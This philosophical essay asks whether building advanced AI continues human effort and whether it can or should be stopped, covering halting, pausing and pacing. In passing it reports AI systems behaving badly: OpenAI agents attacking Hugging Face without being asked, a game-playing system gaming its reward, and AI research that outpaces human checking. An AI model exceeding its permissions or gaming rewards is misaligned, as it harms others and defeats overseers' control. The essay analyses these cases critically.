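# Is building advanced machines a natural continuation of human effort, and can or should it be stopped?

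## The argument and its terms

People who build artificial intelligence (AI), people who regulate it and scholars who study technology in general disagree about whether anyone can stop its development, and about whether anyone should try. Those who want to press on expect cures for major diseases and much faster economic growth. Those who want to hold back fear that humans will lose control of the systems, or will use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some people, including heads of AI companies, hold both views at once. One argument comes up again and again in this dispute. Set out in full, it has six steps:

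1. Building ever more capable machines continues what humans have always done.
2. Nothing stops people for long from doing what they do by nature.
3. If some developers stop, others will go on.
4. So nobody can halt AI progress.
5. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible.
6. So the live question is how to steer AI, and higher stakes make the steering more important.

Few people state all six steps together, but most of the steps have prominent defenders. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that people are "tool-builders with an inherent drive to understand and create". He placed roughly human-level AI in the same line as electricity, the transistor, the computer and the internet, though he added that in another sense it is hard not to think that this time is different. In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely, who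 rejects the argument, quotes a 2019 remark by Altman, "Technology happens because it is possible". Lovely also gives step 3 as the usual reasoning inside AI companies, that if they don't build it, someone less responsible will. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, combined steps 4 and 6 in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) when he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it."

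### How the steps hang together

Steps 1 to 4 are claims of fact. History bears on the first two, and the third is a forecast of how companies and governments will behave. But the word "natural" tends to imply approval, so a reader who accepts step 1 as a description may also end up agreeing that the activity is good. Step 5 is a claim about duty that philosophers call "ought implies can". Step 6 combines a question of fact, whether people can steer AI, with a question of value, how much they should care about doing so.

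Rejecting one step does not always require rejecting the others. Step 4 is supported by both human nature and competition, and either would be enough alone. Someone can therefore reject step 1, because a machine that outthinks its makers has no precedent in earlier tools such as hammers and steam engines, and still believe that nobody can stop AI because rival companies and states will keep developing it.

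One can also accept step 4 and reject step 6. Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy", published an essay titled "The future of AI is already written". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago paraphrases its advice as "if you can't beat them you might as well join them". *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, sums up this outlook in two theses: people discover technologies rather than forge them, and they do not control which path they take. If so, the direction of AI is as fixed as its arrival, and no one can steer it. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits describes a milder version of this view in business, education, science and defence. The message there is that people can learn to use AI or be left out of the future, which also means adapting to the technology rather than steering it.

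Step 4 also supports less than people often conclude from it. Even if nobody can halt AI, somebody may be able to slow it. Amodei himself argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), while still calling stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable." It also matters who finds stopping impossible. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described a growing consensus among America's AI developers that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no single company can risk slowing down alone. Step 5 would free such a company from any duty to stop the whole field, but it would not free all the companies and governments together from trying to reach an agreement. It also leaves open whether the company should build the technology itself, which it can always decline to do.

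Higher stakes are a reason to do more of whatever works, but they favour steering over halting only if steering was already more effective for the same effort. Let S be the size of a possible disaster, and suppose that a given amount of effort lowers its probability by a if spent on steering and by b if spent on trying for a halt. The two efforts are then worth aS and bS, so doubling S doubles both and leaves their order unchanged. Step 4 settles which is larger by setting b to zero. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, questioned this step in November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", yet urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable and that the only question left is how to build it safely.

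### What the companies are building

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. They are general in that a single system writes software, drafts contracts and works on proofs, unlike a chess program or a spam filter. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The frontier moves quickly. GPT-4 was there in March 2023, and in December 2026 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra there (*AI #197*, 2026).

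To make such a system, developers choose the layout of a large network of simple calculating units, gather a vast body of text and other data, and run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, a little at a time, so that it predicts the data better. This procedure is called training, and the resulting network is called a model. Developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line, as programmers do with a banking app. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions but cannot foresee exactly what will result. The most expensive and time-consuming stage is pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

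Training the most advanced models takes computing power, supplied by huge numbers of specialised chips running together in data centres. Altman offers a rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. In symbols, I ≈ k log R, where I is intelligence, R is resources and k is a constant. Multiplying R by ten adds the same amount, k log 10, whatever the model's starting size, so each equal gain takes about ten times the resources of the one before. Nobody has an agreed unit for I, and Altman sells the product, so the rule is better treated as a rough summary of a trend. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares a limit on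 computing power to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers improve the engine. Her example, in an episode published in 2026, is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model of early 2025 rivalled the best American ones although it was reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system that was only the world's best chess player or protein-folder would not qualify. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, distinguishes it from "innovative AI tools", which may bring health and prosperity. The distinction matters because a person may want to stop only superintelligence.

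Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which then do more of that work. It comes in degrees. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the forecaster Eli Lifland, quotes a passage in which Amodei describes both ends of the range. At one end are chores that AI companies have given their models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end are models that build their own successors without any human taking part or understanding what they do. Amodei says no AI can do this yet. The industry is somewhere in between. Rodriguez reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers work.

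Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) noted that by November 2026 OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts claiming to solve 377 open questions in mathematics, while the columnist's bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. Slowing down had become a practical question that year because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei gave both reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

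### Halting, pausing, pacing and steering

In everyday use, people treat the words for holding a technology back as interchangeable. Amodei's bus can help distinguish them if we picture it on a mountain road in fog.

To halt AI development is to end it with no planned restart. To pause it is to stop for a set time or until someone has met a stated condition. To pace it is to go more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. To steer it is to change which systems companies build, in what order and under what safeguards, without aiming at less progress overall. Restraint is the general word for halting, pausing or pacing a technology that people could have pursued faster.

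Proposals are not always labelled accurately. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) did ask for a pause, in which all AI companies would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's later statement on superintelligence calls for a "prohibition", but governments could lift it once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it, so it is really a conditional pause. If scientists never agreed, it would in effect be a permanent halt. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett also propose a conditional pause, in which a developer pauses certain research and development whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities.

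The best-known statement of the pacing position is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Nor did they ask for a lower speed yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare the brakes now and decide later whether to use them.

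### Four things that could stop

Anyone who proposes stopping "AI development" needs to specify which activity they mean, because the term covers at least four: research, the training of stronger models, release and use. A columnist wrote in TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* (2026) that he was unsure what a "full stop" on AI would look like.

Research is the hardest of them to stop, since much of it needs little more than people with ideas and a modest number of chips. Training a frontier model is easier to stop. The same columnist observed that nobody can stop people from writing code, but a government could stop them from training models by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, which only a handful of companies make.

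Most proposed pauses would apply only to training more powerful models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. Rodriguez makes the same point about 2026, arguing that if governments stopped companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Businesses would still find new uses for these models, and researchers could still study them.

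Pausing only training while research continues may gain little time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks but continued smaller experiments. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that this delays dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, a figure they think is slightly too low. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before letting a new model help build the next one. If it did that with every model, the group estimates, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Both estimates come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and the first is for a single delay while the second is for a repeated one. Still, they suggest that which activity is paused can matter more than how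 long the pause lasts.

A stop on release keeps a finished model from all or part of the public. In 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials had assessed its capabilities (Fortune, 2026). But hackers can still steal a model that has been withheld, and its developer can still use it to help develop the next one.

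Of the four activities, use is the one most people encounter and the only one that a school or an employer can stop on its own premises. Eisikovits is encouraged by American school districts that banned phones after years in which smartphones had seemed permanent. The bans are good evidence that people can reverse the use of such a technology, but weak evidence that they can stop training, because manufacturers kept designing better phones throughout.

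## Whether building intelligent machines continues what humans have always done

The English writer Samuel Butler wrote twice about the future of machines for *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and came to opposite conclusions. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter signed "Cellarius", he wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Two years later, in an article now in the collection *Canterbury Pieces*, he called this view a mistake. He now held that machines were extra limbs, and that humans were the animal that had learned to add them to its body. He was writing about much the same machines both times, including the lever, the watch and the steamship.

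Step 1 of the argument, that building ever more capable machines continues what humans have always done, allows both of Butler's readings and at least one more. It could mean that a machine adds to the powers of the person who uses it (extension), that humans make tools and improve on what earlier generations left them (accumulation), or that machines are the next stage of evolution (succession). Any two activities are alike in some respect, so the claim is not very informative unless it specifies how building these machines resembles what humans did before. The readings also differ on whose effort the new machines would be continuing.

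### Extension: machines as extra organs

Ernst Kapp, a German geographer, worked out the extension reading in detail. He fled to Texas in 1849 after being prosecuted for sedition and farmed there until 1865. Esposito (2019), in *En el principio era la mano*, suggests that frontier farming fed his interest in how tools relate to anatomy. In *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877), Kapp argued that people unconsciously give their tools the forms of their own organs, which he called organ projection. A forearm with a clenched fist is a natural hammer. In a stone hammer, the wooden handle lengthens the arm and the stone replaces the fist. A bent finger becomes a hook, and a hollow hand becomes a bowl. Even a steam mill grinds with a millstone, which does the work of molars. In a passage quoted on organism.earth's page *Ernst Kapp*, he also counted scientific instruments for weighing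 the smallest particles as organ projections.

Taken literally, the theory fails for many machines. No part of the human body turns freely on an axle, so nobody can have copied the wheel from one. Kapp makes a more useful point when he quotes the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that whatever intelligence appears in a machine's work belongs to the person who built it. In a line quoted in Urbanomic's *Global Vertebral Telegraphy & Neural Neuzeit*, Kapp treats the likeness between the telegraph and the nervous system as self-evident, but he refused to call a railway or a telegraph network an organism. Esposito explains the refusal by comparing it to a portrait of Louis XVI, which resembles the king but is not a king.

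The philosopher Andy Clark dropped the requirement that tools look like organs. In *Natural Born Cyborgs* (2001), an essay for the website Edge, he described people as "human-technology symbionts", whose thinking takes place partly in the things around them. He added in a later book, quoted in First Things' *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, that the "biological skinbag" has not confined the human mind since at least the first meaningful words.

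In 1998, Clark and David Chalmers proposed a test for when a tool counts as part of someone's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up where other people would remember them. They counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily and automatically trusts what he finds. They also noted that Otto had accepted each entry as true when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this was necessary. A chatbot on a phone is as easy to reach as the notebook, but a sensible user checks its answers, and many of them are things the user never knew or believed. So a language model passes the test best when it does little more than store and retrieve information, and is more like a colleague when it works out something new.

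A machine extends human effort, then, only if its user sets the aim and can make the result their own. The effort that continues is the user's, so it matters who the user is. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) challenges the AI companies on this question. He agrees that technologies extend human capabilities, but argues that the agendas behind general AI are those of corporations and their billionaire owners. Much of his evidence is that some futurists and executives wish to live forever, which does little to explain why thousands of engineers and customers take part. But his question doesn't depend on that evidence. Butler made the same point in 1865, when he joked that a rich man has more limbs than a poor man because he can attach a ship or a thousand horses to himself.

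Davis also wrote that technologies are made "exclusively by human activity". This claim hardly needed defending in 2021, but it does now that AI systems write some of the code for later AI systems.

### Accumulation: skill that outlives its owner

The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought our species should have been called *Homo faber*, the human who makes, rather than *Homo sapiens*. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), he defined intelligence as the ability to make artificial objects, especially tools for making tools, and to keep varying them. By this definition, machines that help build machines look ordinary. Blacksmiths forge their own tongs, and engineers have long used lathes to cut parts for better lathes, though the engineers alone decided what the better lathes should be like.

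In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that individuals are not clever enough to invent most of what they rely on, and that they depend on cumulative culture, the techniques that people copy, alter and pass on. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha had lived for generations. Burke and Wills ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha knew how to make safe, but they did not follow the whole method, and they grew weaker and died.

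Henrich had published a simple model of the process in 2004. Suppose that N people each try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most of them do worse, and the most common result falls short of the master's skill by an amount α. But attempts vary, by an amount β, and now and then someone does better than the master. The average skill of the group then changes from one generation to the next by

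Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where z is average skill and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The first term is what the group loses through bad copying. The second is what it gains from lucky attempts, and it grows with the number of people trying. Skill rises only if N is above exp(α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, the group needs about 83 learners. If the skill is harder to copy and α is seven times β, it needs about 616.

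Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have given up bone tools and fishing for scaled fish after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. But some researchers think Tasmanians had good reasons to drop these practices, and Vaesen and colleagues (2016) found little support in the archaeological record for population size as a general explanation of how complex tools become. Still, nobody disputes that people can lose techniques as well as gain them, so the evidence does not support taking "accumulation" to mean steady progress.

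AI fits well with the view that building intelligent machines continues earlier human effort. Its developers build on centuries of mathematics and engineering, and a language model gets its abilities from text that millions of people wrote. This effort is collective, and most of the people who contributed to it never had AI in mind.

But Henrich's equation doesn't require the learners to be human. A company could raise N without hiring anyone by running thousands of AI agents that learned from one another's results. If the agents were copies of one model, the gain would be smaller than the equation predicts, because the equation assumes independent attempts and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Still, skill could keep accumulating through the same process while people did less and less of the learning, and the process would then no longer be a human one.

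### Succession: machines as heirs

Butler's 1863 letter is an early and complete statement of the succession reading, though he meant it at least partly as a joke. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in New Zealand. In the letter he traced all machines back to the lever, as biologists trace species to a common ancestor, and treated the pocket watch as a smaller descendant of thirteenth-century clocks. In his account, people kept and improved the useful machines, which did for machines what natural selection does for animals. He wrote that humans would eventually be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, later offered a more cheerful version of Butler's "mechanical kingdom", describing technology as a seventh kingdom of life.

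Butler concluded that people should destroy every machine at once, which would surprise many who use the idea today. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he added, it would only prove that "the mischief is already done". He saw both the continuity and the prospect that people would find the process impossible to stop as grounds for alarm.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the same prospect in *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, he foresaw a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not consider this a loss, because he held that a person is a pattern rather than a body and would survive in a machine that ran the pattern of their mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* replies that a being with perfect memory, new senses and far faster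 thought would have so little in common with the person it came from that the change would be a "radical disjunction". It compares us to a lemur-like ancestor trying to imagine a good human life. This reply is strong against Moravec's claim of personal survival, but weaker against the modest claim that machines might inherit something from us, as children do, without being us.

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on systems that learn from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued from four premises that intelligent machines will succeed humans. The premises were that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton said that people can choose whether to see such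 machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. If he is right about the choice, the history of machines does not settle whether they are a continuation of humanity. People would have to decide what qualities would make a machine an heir, and then check whether the machine had them.

Effective accelerationists, who formed a movement on social media in 2022, look to physics instead. Their leading figure, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, borrows from Jeremy England's work on the physical origins of life. For a small system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, the likelihood of a given sequence of changes, compared with the likelihood of the same sequence in reverse, is

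P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT),

where Q is the heat that the system gives off along the way and k is Boltzmann's constant. The more heat a change releases, the less likely it is to undo itself. England suggested that matter under a steady supply of energy may therefore drift, in some conditions, towards arrangements that absorb and shed energy well, and that living things are among them. The accelerationists add that intelligent civilisations and their machines do this better still, so that to build AI is to go along with a tendency of the universe.

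The formula cannot support this conclusion, because it applies to forest fires as much as to data centres, and to a society that stops building AI as much as to one that continues. It also does not show which changes are good. And if the universe is the one making the effort, people are only one of its means, which is an odd basis for calling AI a continuation of *human* effort.

For machines to succeed humans in Butler's sense, they must produce the next generation and pass on their own traits, not just improve. As long as people choose which designs to keep, the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection, and breeders can change their minds. Butler recognized this and reassured his readers that the "parturition" of machines would "remain always in our hands", although he allowed elsewhere in the letter that machines might one day develop the means to reproduce.

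### The case for a break

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology broke with its past well before AI. In essays and books of the 1970s, he described earlier technology as a possession, a set of tools and skills that served fairly fixed purposes and changed slowly. He saw modern technology as an enterprise that never settles, because each success creates new purposes that require new devices. Its effects also reach much further. A medieval farmer could ruin a field, but a modern industry can alter the climate for people not yet born, who may be unable to reverse the change. Jonas based an ethics of caution on this difference.

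Jonas's contrast is too sharp as history, since Henrich's work shows that old techniques were always spreading, improving or disappearing. But the change in reach is real. It also separates inventions that are usually listed together, with the hand axe on one side and the power loom and AI on the other. Someone who accepts Jonas's view could still say that AI continues what people have done since about 1800, but not that it continues what they have always done. They would also have less reason to be reassured by how well things went before then.

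Hannah Arendt objected to treating all this activity as one kind. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguished labour, which keeps bodies alive and leaves nothing lasting behind, work, which makes durable things such as tables and tools, and action, which takes place between people, as when someone founds a city or starts a revolt. Unlike a carpenter, who knows what a table will look like before starting and can take it apart afterwards, someone who acts starts a chain of events whose outcome nobody can foresee or undo. Arendt worried that modern scientists had begun to *act* into nature, setting off processes such as nuclear reactions rather than making things.

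Training a frontier model fits Arendt's description of action better than her description of work, since developers, as Olah puts it, grow a system more than they build it. Developers can delete a model, so training one is easier to undo than a revolt, at least until someone copies the model or it affects the world. Arendt thought people cope with the risks of action by making promises and forgiving one another. Both happen between people who can answer for what they do, and it is far from clear that either works with a model.

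Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known recent version of this case in a Berkeley speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are just clothes on a chair. But when we turn on the light with AI, he said, we see "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He also complained that some people spend large sums to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

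Clark had two kinds of evidence. The first is that AI systems do things nobody intended. In 2016, he and Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, described a system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the system circled through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because this earned a higher score. The second is that models increasingly give signs of recognising what they are and what situation they are in, which he compared to a hammer coming off the production line and remarking that it is a hammer. He added that his argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious, because behaviour nobody can explain or predict is dangerous either way.

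Unpredictability alone does not make AI a break with the past. People have bred dogs and brewed beer for thousands of years with little idea of why it worked, and both can turn out badly. If growing something one does not understand counts as a human tradition, AI belongs more with farming and brewing, which deal with living things, than with toolmaking, so comparing it to a hammer is misleading. But Clark also said that AI had reached the stage where it "improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency", which no dog or yeast has ever done.

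### From the hand axe to the AI researcher

For most of the time that our ancestors have made tools, they did not make ever more capable ones. The hand axe, the oldest tool in the usual lists, clearly extends the hand, which fits Kapp's account, but its design changed remarkably little from about 1.7 million years ago until some 200,000 years ago. Corbey and colleagues (2016) proposed that genes, and not only teaching, helped to fix its shape.

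With an abacus, a merchant can do longer sums than most people can do in their heads. The beads hold the intermediate results while the merchant does the arithmetic, and anyone who knows the method can check each step. Expert users can eventually calculate by moving imaginary beads, so they keep some of the ability they gained from the abacus even without one. The merchant also benefits from accumulated knowledge, having learned the method from others.

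The power loom is where extending human powers first meant replacing people. It let factory owners make far more cloth by taking the place of people who wove by hand. By the usual estimates, Britain had around 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and fewer than 50,000 in 1850. The people who still worked in weaving had to keep pace with the machine, which Arendt thought was the main difference between a machine and a hand tool. So a machine can extend the powers of humanity as a whole without extending those of the person working beside it. The loom was still not a successor to humans, because engineers designed every later loom.

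An autopilot can go from extending a pilot to replacing the pilot during a single flight. The pilot chooses the route, and the autopilot holds the course. Andy Clark treats the pilot as one component in a larger system that solves the problem of flying, according to Bookshare's synopsis of his book. The autopilot still extends the pilot if the pilot can follow what the system is doing and take over from it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots misread the situation and put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The crew was formally in charge throughout, but for a few minutes they could neither follow what the system was doing nor take over from it.

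An AI system that does research on its successor challenges every reading of the continuity claim. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its agents did three days of work for every day a researcher worked, but this is the company's own measurement, and an agent's day may be worth much less than a person's. If the researchers choose the questions and can tell a good result from a bad one, the agents extend them, much as a large staff would. If the agents also choose the experiments and judge the results, and do so faster than anyone can check, they have replaced the researchers, even if a person still approves each model. Accumulation would continue in both cases, but in the second, Butler's comforting assumption that machines cannot reproduce without us would begin to fail. No earlier machine in the series tests that assumption, since even a loom that replaced every weaver in Britain could not have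 designed another loom.

### What is left of the continuity claim

Much of today's AI use extends human effort, as when a lawyer has a chatbot draft a contract and then corrects it. This becomes less true as the systems do more on their own, and companies are working hard to make them do more. Some future machines may turn out to be humanity's successors. But human effort would then have stopped mattering, so succession cannot show that building those machines continues human effort.

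Accumulation is the strongest argument for continuity. AI came out of a long history in which people learned from one another and made new tools from old ones. This is compatible with the break that Jonas and Jack Clark describe, because a long process can still produce something unlike anything before it. For example, evolution had been producing animals for hundreds of millions of years before one species learned to write.

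Continuity with the past also proves very little about AI in particular. The same history led to vaccines and to nerve gas, and a chemist who refuses to make nerve gas is still part of it. People accumulate prohibitions as well as techniques. In villages on the Fijian island of Yasawa, Joseph and Natalie Henrich found that pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid moray eels, sharks and several other kinds of seafood. These are among the species most likely to carry a dangerous toxin, and the women learned to avoid them from mothers, grandmothers and respected elders, just as people learn to make a fish trap.

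## Whether a natural drive is unstoppable or good

Step 2 of the argument is that nothing stops people for long from doing what they do by nature. People who accept this often conclude that nobody should try to stop them. The first claim is a prediction and the second is a judgement, and either can be true without the other. Breastfeeding is natural, and most people think it good, yet by the early 1970s only about a quarter of American mothers did it. Nobody has yet stopped ageing, but few doctors think its effects should therefore go untreated.

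### What a claim about human nature can mean

Philosophers disagree about whether "human nature" refers to anything at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* notes. The philosopher of biology David Hull doubted that it does. Natural selection works on differences, so a species has to vary. All humans alive today might share some trait, but that would be largely an accident of this moment in evolution. Hull concluded in *On Human Nature* (1986) that anyone who bases ethics on such a trait is basing it on "historical happenstance".

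Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts that Hull's argument defeats the idea that human nature is a set of properties all humans must have to be human. He defends a more modest idea, that human nature is the set of properties humans tend to have because of how their species evolved, such as walking on two legs, fear at an unexpected noise, and the capacity to speak. He compares a description of human nature to a field guide, which tells birdwatchers what a species is typically like. On his account, the belief that water is wet is not part of human nature, even though most humans hold it, because they learn it from experience.

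Curiosity and tool use probably pass both tests. Training neural networks fails both, since few people do it and all of them had to learn how. So step 2 can show at most that frontier AI grows out of human nature, not that it is part of it. Even the traits that are part of human nature are less fixed than the word "nature" suggests. On Machery's account, some people lack these traits, the traits can change as the species evolves, and some of them develop only in the right surroundings, just as children learn to speak only if they encounter language.

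However, Hull's emphasis on variation is awkward for people who want to restrain AI. Nearly everyone is curious, but people differ enormously in how much they want to build a machine smarter than themselves. Restraint has to work on the most determined people, and a description of the typical human would leave them out.

### The gap between a drive and a product

Building frontier AI takes scarce chips and a great deal of money as well as curiosity and determination. Altman put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Investors, chip makers, electricity suppliers and governments must all cooperate, and they do so mostly for reasons other than curiosity. Any of them could refuse, even if people remained just as curious.

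A drive that is always present cannot explain why a particular product appears when it does. People were presumably as curious 50,000 years ago as they are now, but they lacked the knowledge, wealth and institutions to build data centres. Governments can influence all three. Curiosity can also be satisfied in different ways. If a government stopped researchers from training larger models, they could study the existing ones instead. The fact that everyone is curious therefore does not mean that a particular kind of research cannot be stopped.

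AI may be harder to stop than a restaurant because intelligence is useful for almost any purpose. People who want cures, profits or military power all have a reason to want more of it, so removing one motive leaves the others. But this argument rests on usefulness and rivalry, which belong to step 3. It would apply just as well to a species with no natural interest in machines.

### Revenge, duels and war

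Societies can hold back a natural drive for long periods, as they have with revenge. In *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson looked at 60 societies and found blood feuds, the execution of killers or at least an expressed desire for blood revenge in 57 of them. Yet the criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that killings in England fell from around 20 a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. Historians disagree about how much of the fall was due to courts taking over punishment from families, and how much to changing manners and better surgery. Hardly anyone thinks that people stopped feeling vengeful. When Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets surveyed American university students in 1993, most of the men and most of the women said they had fantasised about killing someone.

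Duelling shows more clearly how an institution can change what people do without changing what they feel. English law had long treated killing in a duel as murder, but juries seldom convicted, and a gentleman who refused a challenge lost his standing. In 1844 the army changed its rules so that officers who fought risked dismissal, and it declared that an honourable man could apologise. The last fatal duel between two Englishmen in England took place the following year. Opinion had been turning against duels for some time, so the new rules were not the only cause. But in France and Germany, where a man could still gain respect by fighting, duels continued until the First World War, though French officers were presumably no prouder than English ones.

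War is weaker evidence. Sweden was one of Europe's great military powers in the seventeenth century and has not gone to war with another state since 1814. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and none since. But scholars dispute whether war as a whole has declined, and whether it comes from an evolved disposition in the first place. Partial success may also not be enough for superintelligence. If the fears about it are right, a treaty that prevented nineteen out of twenty attempts to build it might still have failed, whereas a court that prevents nineteen murders in twenty has done very well.

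The institutions that restrained revenge and duelling are as human as the urges. *Human Universals* (1991), by the anthropologist Donald Brown, lists features that anthropologists have found in every society they know of, including toolmaking, law, taboos and punishments for breaking the rules. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume called mankind "an inventive species". He argued that the laws of justice are entirely a human invention, but that they are also natural because people need them so badly and invent them so readily. If being natural made an activity unstoppable, both building machines and prohibiting them would be unstoppable, and we could predict nothing from step 2.

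Defenders of step 2 can reply that a drive looks after itself, while a prohibition needs constant work. Albania's communist government harshly suppressed blood feuds for more than forty years. When it fell in 1991 the feuds came back, and some families resumed quarrels from before the Second World War. An activity that pays well is likely to return even faster, and few activities pay as well as building AI. Suppose that *n* groups could each build a forbidden system, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in any given year. The chance that nobody builds it in *T* years is

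(1 − p)^(nT).

With five groups and a *p* of 10 per cent, the chance of getting through ten years is about half of 1 per cent. If enforcement cuts *p* to 1 per cent, the chance rises to about 60 per cent over ten years but only 8 per cent over fifty. The formula assumes that the groups act independently and that *n* and *p* stay constant, but cheaper chips would raise *n* and better inspection would lower *p*.

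This reply is right that restraint needs permanent upkeep, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to ban a technology once and forget about it. But sewers and criminal courts need permanent upkeep too, and people don't generally consider them futile. Ten years of restraint may also be enough if people need the time for a specific purpose, such as learning how to control the systems.

### From "is" to "ought"

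Hume is also the usual starting point on whether natural things are good. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he complained that writers on morality describe God or human affairs using "is", then suddenly switch to "ought" without explaining the change. Anyone who argues that people are natural builders and therefore ought to be free to build AI makes the same jump. To complete the argument, they would have to add that people ought to be free to do whatever they do by nature. Hardly anyone believes that about revenge, or about bias against outsiders, which Machery gives as an example of a trait that could belong to human nature.

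Hume described an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that becomes taller than the parent tree and kills it. The sapling stands in the same relation to its parent as a child who murders a parent, but nobody blames the sapling. Hume used the case to argue that right and wrong do not lie in such relations. If he was correct, the fact that offspring replace their parents throughout nature is not by itself a reason to welcome or fear machines that replace us as our heirs.

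In *On Nature*, published in 1874 after his death, John Stuart Mill separated two meanings of "nature", a word he thought had caused much of the trouble. It can mean everything that happens, in which case a steam engine is natural because it works by the force of steam. Data centres and laws against them are both natural in this sense, and advice to follow nature is empty because nobody can do anything else. Nature can also mean whatever happens without human intervention. In that sense all deliberate action interferes with nature, and anyone who followed the advice could not put up an umbrella.

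Mill did not trust human instincts either. He thought people gain nearly every admirable quality by overcoming instinct, as they gain courage by overcoming fear. He wanted education to make some inclinations, such as the enjoyment of dominating others, wither from disuse. But he conceded that most natural inclinations must be useful, or the species would have died out.

This concession implies that a natural drive has a good record, but only in conditions where people have already acted on it. A taste for sweet things served our ancestors well until sugar became cheap. Curiosity served them well with fire and hand axes, but that is only slight evidence that it will serve us well with superintelligence. Mill's reasoning applies equally against condemning AI as unnatural, since he held that being unnatural is no argument against anything.

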